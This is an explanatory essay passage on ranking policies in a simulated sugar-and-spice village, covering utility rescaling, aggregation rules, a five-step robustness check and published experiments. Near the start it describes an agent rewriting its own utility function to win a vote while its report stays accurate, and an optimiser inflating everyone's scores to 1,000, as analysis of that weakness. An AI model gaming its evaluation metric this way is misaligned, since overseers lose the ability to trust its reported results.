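
Suppose B rewrites its function so that Z really gives it a happiness of 90. Under a plain sum without payments, Z wins. This raises B's happiness from 2 to 9 even by its old function, so B has a reason to make the change. With payments, B would have to pay 76, which leaves it with −67 by its old function and 14 by its new one. The payment deters B if it judges the change beforehand by its old preferences, though B would be glad to pay once it had changed.

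An audit would find no errors in B's report, because the report is accurate. The designer's own system could exploit the same weakness. If it can edit the agents, the quickest way to raise the village's score is to set everyone's happiness to 1,000 without changing anything else about their lives.

One defence is to keep scoring each agent with its original function. This works against deliberate inflation but ignores changes that might be legitimate. If C learns to enjoy spice after years of eating only sugar, the original function will undervalue its new life. Berdoz and Wattenhofer avoid this difficulty by assuming that preferences never change, and they say it is unclear how to model preferences that do. A designer can at least calculate the score with both the original and current functions and see whether the ranking changes.

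### A procedure for checking a ranking

Better predictions and honest reports would still leave the designer's own choices of unit, rule and weight. The designer can test how much these matter in five steps:

1. List every rescaling of the utilities that would leave the agents' behaviour unchanged.
2. Recompute the ranking under each one.
3. Repeat with other rules, moral weights, population measures and seeds.
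4. Report the rankings that survive all of these changes.
5. For each of the others, name the choice on which it depends.

Which changes belong on the list depends on the kind of choices the villagers make. If they choose between gambles, only changes to the unit and zero point of the utility scale belong on it. If they choose only between guaranteed outcomes, any change that preserves the order of the utilities belongs on it.

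When agents take one another's happiness into account, rescaling their happiness scores can change how they act. Earlier, a utilitarian agent chose the cell that gave it 4 units of sugar and its neighbour 5 over one that gave them 6 and 1. If the designer divided the neighbour's scores by ten, the totals would be 4.5 and 6.1, and the agent would choose the other cell. Because a rescaling like this changes the history of the society, the designer has to run the simulation again. With greedy agents, the designer only needs to recalculate the scores from the saved results.

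The designer cannot try every possible multiplier, but can look for the points where the ranking changes. For example, X no longer has the highest sum when the exchange rate is below 0.15. Knowing this threshold is more useful than knowing only that the ranking is sensitive to units, because readers can judge whether the true rate could plausibly be lower.

Here are the results for the village. The last two rows assume that Z also brings nine children with a utility of 9 each.

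| Choice | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | X, Y, Z |
| Plain sum, 100 added to A's utilities | X, Y, Z |
| Plain sum, A's utilities divided by 10 | Z, Y, X |
| Range normalisation | Z, Y, X |
| Range normalisation with policy W on the list | X, Y, Z, W |
| Range normalisation with three copies of A | X, Y, Z |
| Product | Y, Z, X |
| Maximin | Z, Y, X |
| Total utility, with the children | Z, X, Y |
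| Average utility, with the children | X, Y, Z |

Each of X, Y and Z comes first in at least one row, so no policy ranks above another in every row, and the designer has no basis for announcing that the village should adopt X. The plain sum's result depends on A's unit, on the decision to add utilities, and on leaving the children out.

The weaker conclusion that Y never comes last holds as long as the same three villagers live under every policy. For A and C, Y is exactly halfway between X and Z, and for B it is slightly better than halfway. Any positive weighted sum therefore gives Y more than the average of X's and Z's scores, so Y can't be below both. Multiplying an agent's utilities or adding copies of it doesn't change this. The product and maximin also don't rank Y last, because they favour policies that avoid very low utilities. A designer who mainly wants to avoid the worst choice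 could reasonably pick Y.

This conclusion depends on whether the children count, since Y has the lowest total when they do. It also depends on the distances between each villager's utilities. If the villagers never face gambles, their behaviour shows only that each of them ranks Y in the middle. The designer could then rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 with Y at 0.1, which would give Y the lowest sum, at 0.3, compared with 1 for X and 2 for Z.

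The designer should list the variations before looking at the results, because someone who can change the list afterwards can add variations until almost any ranking breaks, or drop them to protect a favourite. The variations also test different things. Running 500 more seeds can show that a result wasn't luck, but not that A's unit was the right size. Changing from the sum to maximin tests a moral choice, and a ranking that fails this test may still be right for someone who has good reasons to use the sum.

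Shilov and colleagues give a practical example in which a planner can tell commuters which assumption decided the result. In their traffic network, 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters share the last stretch of the journey, where some take a fast road and others a slow one. If the planner only adds up the delays, it doesn't matter who takes the fast road. If the planner also gives extra weight to the longest delay, the long-distance commuters have a claim to the fast road because they have already lost time on the first stretch.

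### A published check

Kremer-Herman and colleagues come close to the third step in their experiments, which varied the agents' selfishness, mixed the populations and used longer runs. The utilitarian societies survived better across seeds and run lengths, but their advantage in wealth depended on measuring total instead of average wealth.

In these checks, the researchers did not try other ways of combining intensity with duration, other discount factors, or other exchange rates between sugar and spice. All three choices affect what the utilitarian agents do, so testing them would require new runs. The researchers have published their configuration files and named the release they used, so anyone could multiply intensity by duration, or change the discount factor to 0.9, and run the same 500 seeds again.
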